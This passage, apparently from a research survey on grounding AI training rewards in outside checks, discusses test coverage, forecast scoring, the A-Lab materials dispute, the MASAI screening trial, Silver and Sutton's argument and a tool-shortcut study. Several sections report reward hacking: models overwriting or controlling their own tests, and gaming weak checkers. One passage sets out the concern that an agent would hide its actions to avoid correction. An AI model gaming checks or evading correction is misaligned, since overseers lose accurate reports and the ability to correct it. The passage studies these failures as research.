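The last row breaks the independence condition because the model controlled its own test. Ordinary program tests more often have a different flaw, which is that they cover too few cases. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker found a wrong repair that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The results for weak tests suggest that such gaps in coverage do little harm until a model learns to find them.

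In another example, models had to infer a logical rule from labelled objects, but some learned to list the labels one by one instead. The checker accepted these lists because it tested only the labels. A checker designed to treat structurally equivalent versions of a puzzle alike kept the reward close to true performance. This kind of check can tell a memorised list from a real rule because the two give different results when the objects change.

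Proof checkers are stricter, but they only check a proof against its formal statement. If someone translates a problem into a theorem about numbers that are both above 5 and below 3, the theorem is true whatever it concludes, because there are no such numbers. An audit of five collections of formal problems reported 4,833 flaws, including empty statements like this one and statements that nobody could prove.

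Gupta and Joshi also report evidence on how often a reliable check is needed. When training alternated between a flawed checker and a perfect one, using the perfect one every 10 steps turned a permanent stall into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using the perfect checker every 2 steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

A small number of well-chosen checks can still be effective. When a majority-vote reward counted only if a proof checker approved the majority answer, results roughly matched those from gold labels (for example, 35.40 against 35.56 on average across nine tests). In another study, labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose them at random. The evidence comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

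### Forecasts

A forecast can be checked against an event that hadn't happened when the model made it, so the answer can't have leaked into the training data. A common score is the Brier penalty, $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

If a model reports probability $p$ for an event whose true probability is $q$, the derivative of its expected squared-error penalty with respect to $p$ is $2(p-q)$, so the penalty is smallest when the model reports the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.27 for a forecast of 95%. Sounding more confident than the evidence allows therefore lowers the model's expected reward, although human raters often prefer such answers.

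New events keep arriving, but they may not cover the cases that matter, just as data from ordinary winters couldn't show whether a model was tracking flu or only the season. Feedback on long-range forecasts also takes years, and some forecasts influence their own outcomes. For example, a widely believed prediction that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money.

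### Experiments on new materials

In a laboratory, researchers can create the cases they need. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) introduced the A-Lab, which tests predictions about which inorganic compounds can exist. Software plans how to make a predicted compound, robots carry out the experiment, and machine learning interprets the result and helps plan the next attempt. According to the abstract on QxMD, a research index, the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

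The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A powder scatters X-rays in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and the analysis compares this pattern with those expected from known or predicted structures. No model controls the measured pattern, but the conclusion that a particular compound is present depends on how the pattern is interpreted.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues disputed the interpretation in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. *Chemistry in Australia* quotes their conclusion that no new materials had been discovered. The predicted structures gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals different elements can share positions, which is a form of disorder. Leeman and colleagues thought that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this disorder.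 An automated analysis that ignores disorder could mistake such a material for the predicted one.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, defended the results with additional data. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. *Nature* later published a correction, which Briefly summarises in *Author Correction*. A manual re-analysis upheld 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The correction also explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

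The correction supports most of the laboratory's identifications but withdraws much of the original claim to novelty. A loop that learns from its own interpretations can still reinforce a mistake in them. A reliable outside check would be a measurement that clearly distinguishes an ordered crystal from a disordered one, analyzed without starting from the prediction.

### A clinical trial

A randomised trial can measure what happens to patients when doctors use a model. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women having mammograms to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each image, as usual. In the other, an AI system first estimated the risk of cancer, and most images then went to only one radiologist. This reduced the number of readings by about 44%.

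The main outcome was the number of cancers that doctors diagnosed after a woman's screening and before her next one. There were 82 among 53,043 women in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 among 52,872 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. A large increase in such cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't establish a decrease.

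This outcome is useful because it includes cancers in women whose mammograms had seemed clear. If the system missed certain cancers because of a cue it relied on, some of them would appear later, whereas an archive labelled from the original readings might record those women as healthy. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in equipment or patients. But the trial tested radiologists working with the system, so it doesn't show what the system relied on. It was also limited to one country and measured nothing after the follow-up period. A hospital that later buys different machines would still need external validation and continued monitoring.

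### The case for grounded rewards

Silver and Sutton argue that AI should be trained mainly on measured outcomes, because imitating people has limits. In their example, a system trained on the reasoning of 1,000 years ago might explain physics in religious terms, and it could overturn those beliefs only by testing predictions against the world. This is a good argument for collecting new evidence, although human writing already contains the results of many experiments.

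Their next premise is that human judgement limits performance, because an expert can't reward a strategy whose value they don't recognise. They point to AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. This supports the premise in areas where checks are exact and easy to run. Physical experiments can be riskier. In a panel discussion reported in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025), the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad explained that a system learning by trial and error to steer protons at CERN could melt the beam pipe with one mistake. Silver agreed that the approach suits areas where mistakes are small.

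Silver and Sutton also claim that the world offers plenty of signals, such as costs, exam results, crop yields and energy use. They accept that an AI that maximised just one of these couldn't serve every user's goals, so they suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals for each goal. For a user who wanted to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and it would adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback would guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

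Finally, they expect people to be able to correct a bad reward gradually. If an AI started making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

Some AI safety researchers object that a measured reward can still be the wrong target. For example, an assistant rewarded for its user's step count could raise it by persuading the user to walk on an injured knee, even if the step counter is accurate. Steps and health ordinarily go together, but an agent that tries hard to increase steps changes the circumstances in which they do. A reward can therefore meet all three conditions for removing a cue and still measure only a proxy for what people want.

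Combining signals helps if one catches failures that another misses. For example, adding a measure of pain would discourage the assistant from recommending walks on an injured knee. But if an agent can score well on every available combination of signals while causing harm, choosing the combination more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Measuring user satisfaction could expose some of these failures, but satisfaction is a form of approval, which an agent might win by flattery.

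The two sides disagree most about whether people would notice a bad reward in time to correct it. Trial and error works well when failures are visible and reversible. The critics expect that a capable enough agent would anticipate being corrected, treat correction as an obstacle to its goal, and hide what it was doing. Neither side has tested its prediction on such agents. The objection already applies in a simpler form to the systems in this section, since a model that overwrites its tests gets a perfect score without solving the problem.

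### A shortcut that survived rewards for correct answers

*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers prevents it from taking shortcuts to reach them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running Python code is more useful. The model could use either tool and got a reward if its final answer matched the gold label. In one version, every factual question began with a meaningless tag that named a web index as the question's source, and no mathematics problem had the tag.

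They then gave the model new mathematics problems, with and without the tag. The table shows how many percentage points the tag added to the rate of web searches on two sets of problems.

| Training | GSM8K (school mathematics) | DeepMath (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Without the tag | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| With the tag on factual questions | +39.2 | +19.9 |
| The same, with a penalty for unnecessary searches | 0.0 | 0.0 |

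The reward was reasonably well grounded, since a language model compared each answer with an existing reference answer. It failed to prevent the shortcut because the training data contained no mathematics problems with the tag. Even with such problems, the model could have searched, ignored the results and still earned the full reward. On GSM8K, the model that had learned the shortcut was right 83.0% of the time with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could easily have missed the problem.

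The researchers also put tags suggesting computer code on the mathematics problems and tested whether the model would run Python on factual questions, but no comparable shortcut formed. During training, the model had improved greatly at factual questions but barely at mathematics. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can associate a cue with a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well.

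However, when they put the code tags on factual questions, the model learned to search, but the tags increased searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. The tag's meaning therefore seems to matter as well as the model's competence, presumably because the model already associated a web index with searching. These conclusions are tentative because each condition had only one training run of 30 steps.

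Breaking the correlation in the training data also prevented the shortcut. Another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, increased searches on DeepMath by 21.7 points when it appeared only on factual questions in training, by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, and by zero when 70% were. The two-feature model described earlier would predict a gradual decline instead of a sudden drop, and a single run at each level can't establish a real threshold. Developers also need to know what the cue is to make this repair.

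The penalty in the last row of the table doesn't require that, but it relied on a judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5 Nano. The judge decided whether each tool use was necessary to answer the question, and the model being trained lost half a point of reward for each unnecessary use. Accuracy on GSM8K problems with the tag rose to 92.8%.

The tag still didn't appear on any mathematics problem during training, so the judge never encountered the mistake that the test measures. It could penalise searches only on tagged factual questions and untagged mathematics problems. This may have taught the model to search according to whether a question required it, or simply to search less. Either could explain the results in the table, because almost no mathematics problems require a search.

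Developers could measure whether a model needs to search by having it answer the same question several times with search and several times without. If search doesn't improve accuracy, the model didn't need it. This would take more computation than asking another model to judge, but it would check the answers against gold labels instead of relying on that model's opinion.
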